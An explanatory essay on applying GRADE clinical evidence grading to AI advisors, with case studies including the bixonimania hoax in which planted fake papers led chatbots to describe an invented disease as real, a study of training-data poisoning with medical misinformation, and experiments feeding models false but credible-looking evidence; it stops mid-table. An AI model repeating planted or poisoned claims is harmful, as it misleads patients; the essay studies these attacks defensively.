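# Using clinical evidence grading to protect AI advisors from persuasive but weak claims

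## How clinicians grade evidence, and why an AI advisor might do the same

Evidence grading means judging, against stated criteria, how much trust a body of research deserves. Panels that write medical guidelines grade evidence before they recommend a treatment. The most widely adopted system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations have endorsed, according to Reed Siemieniuk and Gordon Guyatt's *What is GRADE?* (BMJ Best Practice, 2017). An AI advisor here means a language model, with or without search, whose answer recommends what to believe or do. Like a guideline panel, it has to turn documents of very uneven quality into advice. The panels' rules might keep it from following a weak claim, meaning one with poor supporting evidence, whether or not it is true.

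Suppose someone who drinks four cups of coffee a day asks an advisor whether to stop, for fear of pancreatic cancer. The advisor's search returns one long, well-written magazine article. It opens with a heavy coffee drinker who died of the disease at 52, proposes a biological mechanism, and reports several studies in which patients with the cancer had drunk more coffee than people without it, with the risk rising cup by cup. The article is invented for this example, but studies of that kind exist. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several that found this gradient and explains that the cause was smoking, not coffee. Smokers drank more coffee, and the more they smoked, the more coffee they drank. So the article could report every study accurately and still give the wrong advice. The error lies in the design of the studies, not the writing, and a GRADE assessment starts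 with study design.

### Questions, outcomes and starting levels

Assessors first write the question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025), the first of seven BMJ articles that condense GRADE to its essentials, explains how. The assessors then look for the best estimate of the effect on each outcome, ideally from a systematic review, which finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a stated method. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because a drug may have good evidence on pain and hardly any on stroke. If they need one overall rating, they usually take the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision.

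The rating expresses certainty of evidence, which is how confident one can be that the true effect is close to the estimate. In Core GRADE, certainty is defined more precisely as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, either no effect (the null) or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. BMJ Best Practice defines four levels of certainty, and *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides wording for each.

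| Certainty | Meaning | Wording for a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is similar to the estimate, with a lot of confidence | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | The treatment may improve the outcome |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | It is very uncertain whether the treatment helps |

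Randomised trials start with a rating of high. Observational studies start at low because people who receive a treatment tend to differ from people who do not, and statistical adjustment seldom removes the whole difference (the remainder is called residual confounding). A case series also starts at low, but almost always drops to very low because it describes only people who had the treatment and has no comparison group. A single anecdote, such as a coffee drinker who died at 52, carries even less weight.

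The starting level is only a presumption. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a database study, with no control group, of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 had bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel. These events hardly ever happen to people who have not had the procedure, so the estimate is as trustworthy as one from a rigorous trial, even without a control group. An advisor that accepted only randomised trials would discard this study.

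### Five reasons to rate down

From the starting level, assessors can take off one level, or sometimes two, for each of five problems.

**Risk of bias** is the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. Reviewers assess it one study at a time. RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials, covers five domains: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. In each domain, the reviewer answers "signalling questions" about what the investigators did, and an algorithm turns the answers into a judgement. ROBINS-I does the same for non-randomised studies across seven domains and rates the risk as low, moderate, serious or critical. Reviewers using the revised version must first list the relevant confounders, which for coffee and pancreatic cancer would have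 included smoking if the reviewer knew the subject.

These tools give assessors a fixed list of things to check. GRADE alone requires an assessor to consider risk of bias, and RoB 2 adds specific items to look for in the study report, such as how the investigators concealed the allocation. Assessors must still use judgement, and users of RoB 2 often disagree with one another. The rule for calling a whole study "high risk" also varies. One review of drugs against gastrointestinal bleeding applied the label after a single bad item, while a review of antipsychotics and fractures required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable.

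To judge the risk of bias across a whole body of evidence, assessors look at how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled result. They usually rate the evidence down if that share is above about 55% to 65%. If low-risk studies carry an appreciable share, assessors compare the results of the two groups. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three trials at low risk of bias, with 1,288 patients, found that the drugs shortened the hospital stay by 1.0 day, while six trials at high risk, with 359 patients, found 4.4 days. The reviewers kept only the low-risk trials and did not rate down. An AI advisor that had retrieved only the other six would have reported more than four times the benefit. Flaws in a trial do not always bias its results, however. In a review of colostrum for preterm infants, both groups of trials gave nearly the same answer, so the reviewers pooled them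 all and again did not rate down.

**Inconsistency** means unexplained disagreement between studies on the same question. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two hypothetical sets of four trials. In the first set, the relative risks run from 0.71 to 0.76 and pool to 0.73, meaning the bad outcome is 27% less frequent with treatment. In the second, two trials give 0.44 and 0.45, while the other two give 1.25 and 1.17, which would mean harm. That set pools to 0.74, so the two sets look alike if only the pooled figures are reported. Assessors therefore compare the individual estimates, check whether their confidence intervals overlap, and see whether the studies fall on opposite sides of the threshold. When only one study exists, they never rate down for inconsistency. This is a problem for an AI advisor, because a document read alone passes the test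 automatically, even if a search would find a contradicting trial.

**Indirectness** is a mismatch between the people, treatment, comparison or outcome studied and those in the question asked. Even sound trials can become indirect over time. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes antibody treatments for covid-19 that reduced deaths in trials in 2020 and 2021. When the omicron variants arrived, laboratory work showed that the antibodies neutralised them poorly, and a World Health Organization panel moved to strong recommendations against the drugs, although nobody had found a fault in the original trials. The comparison can also be a poor match. Eight trials made newer antipsychotics look less toxic by comparing them with haloperidol at 20 mg a day, well above the recommended dose. Guyatt and colleagues worry most about surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that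 stand in for what patients care about. In kidney failure, an effect on blood calcium and phosphate is such a poor guide to fractures that assessors would lower the evidence rating by two levels. Bone density is a better surrogate, and they might lower the rating by only one level for it.

**Imprecision** concerns random error, and assessors judge it from the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. Another meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies) found that corticosteroids for pneumonia led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so an assessor who asks whether the drugs save any lives does not lower the rating. If the question is whether they save at least 10 lives per 1,000, the rating drops by one level because the interval includes smaller effects. For a lower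 steroid dose in vasculitis, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels.

Large effects in small trials often fail to replicate, so when a relative risk reduction exceeds about 30% or 40%, assessors also check whether the studies together have as many patients as a single properly planned trial would need. That calculation usually allows a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. A reviewer once asked Guyatt about a lone trial with a handful of events in the control group, one in the treatment group, and a confidence interval that excluded the possibility of no effect. The reviewer feared that the evidence would be rated too highly under GRADE. In a reply published on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, Guyatt called it "clearly low certainty and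 quite possibly very low". A persuasive document would be built on just this kind of single, striking trial.

**Publication bias** is the hardest of the five to detect, because the assessor has to make inferences about missing studies. One comparison checked journal articles against the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 74 registered antidepressant trials. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only 3 were published as not positive. The journals therefore contained 51 of the trials, 48 of them apparently positive, and even a careful reader could not have learned the results of the other 23 from those papers. When assessors don't have files like the FDA's, they look for a suspicious absence of small negative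 studies, or for a literature made up of small industry-funded trials. They then record publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

### Three reasons to rate up

Assessors can also raise observational evidence above its starting grade of low, most commonly because the effect is large. If well-conducted studies find that an exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, assessors consider raising the grade one level, and if the difference is more than fivefold, they consider raising it two. They do this because confounders strong enough to produce such effects are rare. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which would justify raising the grade one level.

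A dose-response gradient, where more of the cause goes with more of the effect, can also justify rating evidence up. The coffee article describes such a gradient, so an advisor that applied this rule mechanically would have raised its confidence in a false claim. Guyatt and colleagues use the case to warn assessors not to rate up when they suspect that the apparent cause merely occurs alongside the real one. The coffee studies therefore keep a low rating at best, and the advisor should not base its answer to the coffee drinker on them.

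The remaining reason to rate evidence up is confounding that would work against the observed effect. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and these patients still did better than the rest, the drug's true benefit is probably larger than the one observed, because the imbalance would have hidden part of it. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists this criterion as "residual plausible opposing bias," and BMJ Best Practice also includes it. The simplified Core GRADE keeps only the other two.

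### Grading six trials

*Core GRADE 5* illustrates the steps with a review of a small body of evidence on mitral stenosis, in which a heart valve has become too narrow. Doctors can widen the valve through a catheter or by surgery, and the reviewers wanted to know which procedure better prevents symptoms of heart failure over the long term. They found six randomised trials with 458 patients. The difference in valve area was 0.13 square centimetres, with a confidence interval from 0.09 in one direction to 0.35 in the other. The reviewers interpreted this as little or no difference in symptoms.

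Evidence from six randomised trials starts with a rating of high certainty. None of these trials measured long-term symptoms, however. They measured the area of the valve opening at 30 months, on the reasoning that patients with larger openings generally have fewer symptoms. This is serious indirectness, which lowers the rating to moderate. The confidence interval was too wide, which lowers it to low, and the trials' results were inconsistent, which lowers it to very low. In the standard wording, the honest answer to a patient is that it is very uncertain how the two procedures compare for long-term symptoms. It would also have been accurate, and much more persuasive, to say that six randomised trials found little or no difference.

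### Certainty is separate from the strength of a recommendation

A GRADE panel also judges how strongly to recommend an action. A strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed people would choose the action. A weak one, also called conditional, means that informed people would choose differently from one another, so doctor and patient should decide together. Low certainty in the evidence makes a weak recommendation more likely, but a panel that is sure of an effect may still recommend weakly because the action costs a lot, its benefits and harms are closely balanced, or patients vary widely in what they value.

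In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) advises making strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate, except in special circumstances. For example, a resuscitation guideline on Guideline Central strongly recommends 100 to 120 chest compressions a minute despite very low-certainty evidence. A rescuer has to press at some rate and cannot wait for a trial. The WHO panel on covid-19 antibodies also made a strong recommendation on very indirect evidence, in that case against treatment.

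A useful answer from an AI advisor gives both the recommendation and the quality of the evidence behind it, such as "do this, although the studies behind it are poor". An advisor that said nothing because the evidence was graded low would fail the rescuer. If it instead took a strong recommendation as proof of strong evidence, it would tell the user that science had settled a question the guideline rates as very uncertain.

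### The argument for borrowing the rules

The case for giving such rules to an AI advisor can be put in terms of probability. When a document supports a claim, Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which belief should move:

odds after reading = odds before × P(document if the claim is true) / P(document if the claim is false)

A document's likelihood ratio is the probability that it would appear if its claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and the document should not change an AI advisor's confidence in the claim, however well written it is. Good prose is nearly as easy to produce for a false claim as for a true one, and language models have made both easy, so eloquence alone has a ratio close to 1. A positive result from a well-run trial can have a higher ratio, because such a trial usually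 comes out negative when the treatment is useless.

Suppose a claim that a new treatment works has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone reads the evidence. The ratios that follow are illustrative, and GRADE does not include such numbers.

Suppose a treatment has a 10% probability of working, or odds of 1 to 9. An eloquent case report would appear with probability 0.9 if the treatment works and 0.6 if it does not, since some patients recover anyway and somebody writes about them. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.5, so the report raises the odds to 1.5 to 9 and the probability to 14%. For a positive randomised trial with 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, which would raise the probability from 10% to 64%.

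The result changes if the same trial also has a 20% chance that bias alone makes it positive, whether or not the treatment works. If the treatment works, the chance of a positive result is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.84. If it does not, the chance is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. The ratio falls from 16 to 3.5, and the probability that the treatment works, given a positive result, is 28%. Bias has little effect on the chance of a positive result when the treatment works, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.24 when the treatment does not, and the trial's abstract could look the same with or without that bias.

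The same arithmetic applies to two other reasons for rating down, inconsistency and publication bias. If a second, equally good trial comes out negative, its ratio is 0.20/0.95, and the 64% falls to 27%. An advisor that doesn't look for inconsistent results could miss that trial and stay at 64%. For publication bias, suppose ten teams each run a trial and only positive results are published. At least one positive trial is then almost certain to appear if the treatment works, but there is also a 40% chance of one appearing if the treatment is useless. The existence of a published positive trial therefore gives a ratio of about 2.5.

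| What the advisor has found | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Eloquent case report | 1.5 | 14% |
| Positive trial, no bias | 16 | 64% |
| Positive trial, 20% chance that bias alone makes it positive | 3.5 | 28% |
| One positive and one negative trial, no bias | 3.4 | 27% |
| A published positive trial, after ten attempts | 2.5 | 22% |

A different prior changes the percentages but not their order. From a prior of 50%, the case report raises the probability to 60%, the biased trial to 78% and the unbiased trial to 94%. Rating evidence up also fits the formula. A bowel perforation just after a colonoscopy would be extremely unlikely if the procedure were harmless, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is tiny and the ratio is large even for an uncontrolled study.

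An advisor that weighs documents mainly by how convincing they sound in effect assigns high ratios to the case report and the biased trial. Grading would make it check the features that the ratio depends on. This is becoming more important because persuasive scientific text, like all other text, is getting easier to produce. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study by Spick and colleagues of papers that draw on 36 health datasets. Nine of the datasets together had about 11,577 more papers in 2025 than earlier trends predicted, roughly half of their output that year. Many followed a template in which some predictor "is associated with" some outcome, and the researchers saw signs of AI assistance. These papers passed peer review and appear in indexed journals, so an advisor that used only peer-reviewed sources would still retrieve them.

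Clinical grading does not transfer easily to AI advisors. GRADE rates bodies of evidence, and an advisor that has fetched two or three documents does not have one. It cannot judge inconsistency or publication bias without searching for missing evidence, which is slower and more expensive than reading the documents it fetched. The ratio of 16 also holds only if the trial took place as described. A dishonest author can easily write that a central computer randomised the patients, and fabricated trials have passed formal appraisal.

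GRADE's final step seems to pose the problem most specific to AI. GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically", as BMJ Best Practice puts it, and two people may reasonably reach different grades from the same studies. In the reply about the lone trial, Guyatt goes further and says that if the rating clashes with an expert's considered overall impression, the expert has applied GRADE wrongly and should look again. That is sensible advice for an experienced methodologist. But an eloquent document may have distorted an AI advisor's overall impression, and checking the rating against that impression could then distort the grade too. A designer could leave this step out and hold the advisor to its ratings on each criterion, though this would produce some grades that Guyatt would consider incorrect.

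## Bixonimania, the invented disease that chatbots described as real

In spring 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid disease called bixonimania and put it on the internet to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Its symptoms were pink eyelids and sore, itchy eyes, which the team blamed on blue light from screens. Within weeks, several widely used chatbots were describing it as a real condition. The evidence for bixonimania would earn the lowest GRADE rating, but grading could have helped an AI advisor only if the advisor had the documents and examined them.

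### The planted documents

In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains why she invented bixonimania. She was lecturing to medical and psychology students and found that few knew where language models get their training text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007. She wanted an example that students could trace from a word's first casual mention to a chatbot's answer. Universities and named researchers count as credible sources, so she invented one of each, and she also put the word in blogs. She consulted physicians and patients beforehand to keep the risk of harm low.

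The team published two blog posts on Medium and then two papers on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, went online on 26 April. According to its abstract, the disease affected roughly 1 person in 90,000, and a machine-learning model had analysed millions of images of people exposed to blue light and detected it with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and describes a randomised trial in which a special lamp turned people's eyelids pinker.

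The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and the author's university does not exist. The trial's title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". Its methods section describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals", and its funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the Galactic Triad. Even the disease's name is wrong, because "mania" is a term from psychiatry, not dermatology.

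### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in Nature, quotes chatbot answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and OpenAI's ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted it. Some questions named the disease, while others only asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Futurism reports that the search engine Perplexity also treated the disease as real.

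When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. This is a milder failure than the headlines suggest, though someone who has ruled out the common explanations may be especially ready to accept a rare one.

The trial was not yet online in April, so those answers could have drawn on little more than the two blog posts and, in the last days of the month, the machine-learning paper. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some filter to stop even the preprints, which she calls academia's tabloids because anything can end up there.

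### Citation, retraction and withdrawal

The hoax then entered the medical literature. In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM), at a hospital in India. The study stated that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". Its only reference for that sentence was the fake trial, and its reference list gave the trial's title in full, including the "r-BS design".

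The sentence added no evidence, but it placed the invented disease beside a real correlation that seemed to fit it. Banchhor and colleagues had found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, while those with mild ones averaged 3.1. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models treat the condition as better established, although she describes no test of this.

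Cureus retracted the article by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The *Retraction* (2026) gives the article's three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", as the reason and notes that all three researchers disagree with the decision. Other journals have published similar references. CBS News reports that Maxim Topaz of the Columbia School of Nursing and colleagues audited millions of biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 citations to bogus studies.

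Nature published its report on 7 April 2026. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the trial, almost two years after posting it. The server's notice on *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the machine-learning paper.

Chatbots' answers were still inconsistent in March 2026. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told Nature that month that bixonimania was probably a made-up or pseudoscientific label, and a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. Several systems have given corrected answers since Nature's report. That may have little to do with better judgement of evidence, because anyone who searches for the word now finds news articles and a Wikipedia page about the hoax,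 which a newly invented disease would not have.

### Grading the two preprints

A GRADE assessor would ask whether blue light makes eyelids pinker. The machine-learning paper's abstract mentions no comparison group, so its evidence would start at low certainty and drop to very low. The 92% accuracy is also much less impressive than it sounds. If the model were right for 92% of sick people and 92% of healthy people, screening 90,000 people would probably catch the one real case but would also produce about 7,200 false alarms.

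The trial is a harder test of the rules because it would start at high certainty. An assessor using RoB 2 would first check the randomisation. The methods section of *Bixonimania* describes computer-generated random assignment, but it also describes recruiting fifty people for the exposure group and matching controls to them by age and gender, which is a different design. The table of baseline characteristics gives further reason to doubt the randomisation. At baseline, the exposure group scored 7 for pinkness on a scale from 1 to 10, while the controls scored 4. The exposure group also used screens for 8.5 hours a day, against 5.5 hours for the controls. The p-value for each difference is below 0.001, so proper randomisation would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand trials.

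Other numbers make no sense. The inclusion criteria ruled out anyone with a condition affecting the colour of the skin around the eyes, yet the exposure group's mean score started at 7 out of 10. It then rose to 10, the top of the scale, so all fifty people must have finished with the maximum score. They also scored their own eyelids, knowing that they had a lamp at home.

An assessor could take off two levels for risk of bias and a third for indirectness, since the lamp's range of 500 to 700 nanometres runs from green to red and excludes most of what people call blue light. That would bring the rating to very low before the assessor considered imprecision. In GRADE's standard wording, it would be very uncertain whether blue light causes bixonimania. This is still too generous because it leaves open whether the disease exists. A paper that describes "made-up individuals" should be rejected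 outright, which GRADE's ratings don't provide for.

Most of these faults do not appear in the abstract. It describes a randomised controlled trial with objective measurements and a p-value below 0.001, and it omits the baseline table, the funders and the word "made-up". The only oddities it does include are the wavelengths and a finding about "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z" (the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI). An advisor that graded the abstract alone could initially rate the evidence as high and find little reason to lower the rating except the small sample.

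Anyone who reads the full paper can recognize that it is fake without using GRADE. A checklist would have helped mainly because an assessor has to read the methods section and the tables to answer its questions. The case is therefore good evidence that AI advisors need some kind of check, but much weaker evidence that they need GRADE specifically.

### Remembered and retrieved claims

A chatbot can pick up a claim like this in two ways, and only one of them leaves something to grade.

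The first is training. Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers, or weights, so that it better predicts the next word across an enormous amount of text. If "bixonimania" appears on several pages near "eyelids" and "blue light", the adjustments make these words more likely to appear together in the model's output. The pages do not remain in the model as files. When a user later asks about the disease, the model can produce a fluent sentence about its cause without having the sample size, the baseline table or the joke funders available. Models can recite some passages that appeared very often in their training text, and they can name famous trials, but they cannot reliably recall the details of an obscure preprint. If a grading program asked such a model how the investigators had concealed the allocation, it might get no answer or an invented one.

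The second way is retrieval, in which a search tool fetches a page and adds its text to the model's input beside the user's question. The input then includes the title, methods and funding statement, so the model or a separate program can answer the RoB 2 questions, and a person can check the answers against the page.

Osmanovic Thunström mainly describes the case as a lesson about training data, though she also mentions that chatbots take in information from the live web. The dates suggest that the early answers came largely from search, because the April answers appeared within weeks of the first posts and developers usually need months to train and release a model. If so, there were documents that could have been graded, but nothing examined them. By 2026, newer models could also have learned the claim in training.

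Remembered claims are a more serious problem because it seems to take very little false text to plant one. NYU Langone describes a study in Nature Medicine in which researchers replaced as little as 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation, and the risk of harmful answers rose significantly.

A designer could make an advisor search for a source for every remembered claim that matters to its recommendation, and treat the claim as ungraded if it finds none. For bixonimania, that search would have found the planted papers, so the advisor would still have had to read them carefully.

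### Stem cell clinics among the sources

Search also brings in weak claims that nobody planted as an experiment. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or are good for autism. They ran 540 queries, set in five cities, and collected 5,025 links from the answers. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 23.4% of the links led to businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and only 3.7% to government and other public bodies.

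| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Many of these clinics make unsupported claims, often in scientific language, about treating the three conditions in the study (cerebral palsy was the third). About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autism that none of the questions had mentioned. Snyder and colleagues suspect that these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to rank higher in searches.

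The researchers counted sources, so the percentages do not measure how often a chatbot repeated a clinic's claims. An answer can link to a clinic to warn against it. Still, an advisor could have appraised each linked document by asking what study, if any, supports the clinic's promise. The range from 0.8% to 53% also suggests that developers could remove most such links more crudely, by filtering out certain types of website, but that filter would have let the Cureus article through.

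### Fabricated advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Bixonimania is a single case. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran a systematic test of the same weakness, which The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. They put more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models. (Mount Sinai's own press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts.)

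Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes testing language models on three kinds of text. The first was real hospital discharge notes, each with one fabricated recommendation added by physicians, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The second was health myths from Reddit, and the third was 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and validated. A neutral prompt asked the model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. Other prompts presented the same claim with one of ten fallacious arguments, for example that a senior clinician endorsed it, that many people believed it, or that ignoring it could have serious consequences.

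| Text and prompt | Fabricated claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All texts, neutral prompt | 32% |
| Discharge notes, neutral prompt | 46% |
| Reddit myths, neutral prompt | 9% |
| All texts, a senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All texts, ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |
| All texts, many people support the claim | about 12% |

Acceptance was also low for the clinical scenarios. The gap in acceptance between the discharge notes and the Reddit myths drew the most attention. The two sets contained different false claims, although Science-Based Medicine presents the gap as the effect of writing the same claims in two styles. The Reddit myths, including one about rectal garlic, were already in circulation, and the models' training data probably included rebuttals of many of them. Physicians had made up the errors in the discharge notes for the study, so no rebuttals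 existed. Some of the gap may come from the formal style, but this comparison cannot show how much.

The framing results are easier to interpret because the claim stayed the same and only the argument around it changed. An endorsement by a senior clinician raised acceptance by only about 3 percentage points. An appeal to popularity lowered it by almost 20 points, Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*. Most of the other fallacies also lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. The models seem to have learned that "everyone says so" tends to accompany bad claims. That is useful, but it is a reaction to wording, and someone planting a false claim can leave the phrase out. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a model had rejected a claim because it had checked it or because it was being cautious.

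GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the fabricated claims, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 63.6% for the most susceptible model. Larger models generally did better, and several models with extra medical training did worse than general-purpose ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well accept fewer such claims. But the prompts asked the models to look for errors, which a patient who wants a discharge note summarised will not usually do.

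A grading advisor would look for a study of milk in patients with this kind of bleeding, find none, and report that the cold milk recommendation had no evidence behind it, however official the note looked. It would also flag much of the sound advice in the same note, because discharge notes rarely cite studies. To be usable, it would have to search for evidence on each recommendation itself.

### Doctors judging fabricated abstracts

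Doctors also have trouble with well-written false claims. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a survey experiment from the Journal of Medical Internet Research with 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each physician read four abstracts that GPT-5 had written. Half made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations.

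The physicians said they would act on the accurate abstracts in 31 of 40 cases (78%) and on the false ones in 23 of 40 (58%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.85. Since the interval includes 1, a physician's willingness to act on an abstract may not have been evidence that it was true. Even at 1.35, it was slightly weaker evidence than the eloquent case report in the earlier illustration, which had a ratio of 1.5.

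The physicians also rated each abstract for quality. True and false abstracts scored almost the same for structure (3.23 and 3.20) and grammar (3.40 and 3.43), and the differences in perceived accuracy (3.15 and 2.88) and precision (3.15 and 2.93) were small enough to be due to chance. The abstracts that physicians would act on scored clearly higher for accuracy, precision and structure than those they would not. But a doctor who believes a claim for any reason will tend to rate it as accurate, so these scores are not enough to support Yesil's conclusion that persuasiveness alone drove the physicians' decisions.

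The percentages are rough because they come from 80 ratings by 20 people. They can't be compared with the language models' percentages, because the doctors were deciding whether to act and the models were looking for errors. The rating scales also measured how accurate and well structured an abstract seemed, which differs from quality appraisal in the GRADE sense. A RoB 2 assessment depends on what the investigators did, and abstracts leave out most of that information, so even a trained assessor would have struggled to grade these.

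## Experiments that feed models false but credible-looking evidence

The bixonimania experiment showed that chatbots will repeat a claim from a fake paper, but not which features of a document sway them. To study that, researchers put chosen documents directly into a model's input, vary them, and record how the answer changes. Grading would add little if models already discount poor evidence, but if they respond mainly to something other than the quality of the evidence, an advisor's grades would have to override that response.

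### Relevance, style and credibility

In an early experiment, a text's style hardly affected whether a model agreed with it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, in both orders, and recorded which one its answer agreed with. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, and its win rate was the share of comparisons in which the model agreed with it.

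The paragraphs most relevant to the question tended to win. The researchers measured relevance with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts cover similar subjects. This measure strongly predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4, while reading difficulty and range of vocabulary did not predict it. When the researchers edited the paragraphs, adding scientific references or a neutral tone had no effect or lowered the win rate, but adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially.

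The researchers told these models to use only the supplied text, so the models could not reject both paragraphs or draw on what they already knew. The models also date from 2023. When the researchers asked models to score how convincing a single paragraph was from 1 to 5, the scores had little correlation with the win rates. This result matters more for grading, because it means an advisor could describe a document as weak and still follow it.

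Later models do respond to signs of credibility. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o passages that all contained the correct answer to a science question but differed in strength. The stronger passages cited, for example, a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment rather than an eyewitness. Both models stated higher confidence after the stronger passages, though their accuracy did not always improve. GPT-4o also used answers that a passage had reached by guesswork or vague memory. On 200 science questions, such passages raised its accuracy from 73% to 88%, while its stated confidence fell from 93% to 90%.

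A document's position in the search results can outweigh all of this. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that six frontier models' accuracy collapsed when a single plausible false article appeared at the top of the results in a simulated internet. The models could search without restriction and true pages were available, but they did little extra searching. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse a model's preference for credible sources, according to *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026).

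### False evidence revised until it looks credible

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of false evidence revised until it looked credible. (The first author is Herun Wan, not the Alexander Wan of the 2024 study.) Their dataset, MISBELIEF, starts from 1,600 real news articles in eight subject areas, including health, sport and politics. GPT-4.1 wrote three false claims from each article, one easy to recognise as false, one of medium difficulty and one hard, for 4,800 in total. The hard claims stay close to the article but change its meaning. Language models then wrote three pieces of supporting evidence for each claim, and criticised and revised them over several rounds. After three rounds, the pieces averaged about 50 words. One of them reports that astronomers on Chilean national television expected a solar eclipse to disrupt phone signals.

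Two misinformation experts rated 200 of these pieces for credibility without using a search engine. The average score was 3.79 out of 5, and the researchers counted 89.5% of the pieces as credible. That count includes every score of 3, which the rating guide describes as "somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing", so the experts did not necessarily find all of those pieces convincing.

The models then scored their belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The table gives the average scores for the hard claims.

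| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With evidence revised three times |
|---|---|---|---|
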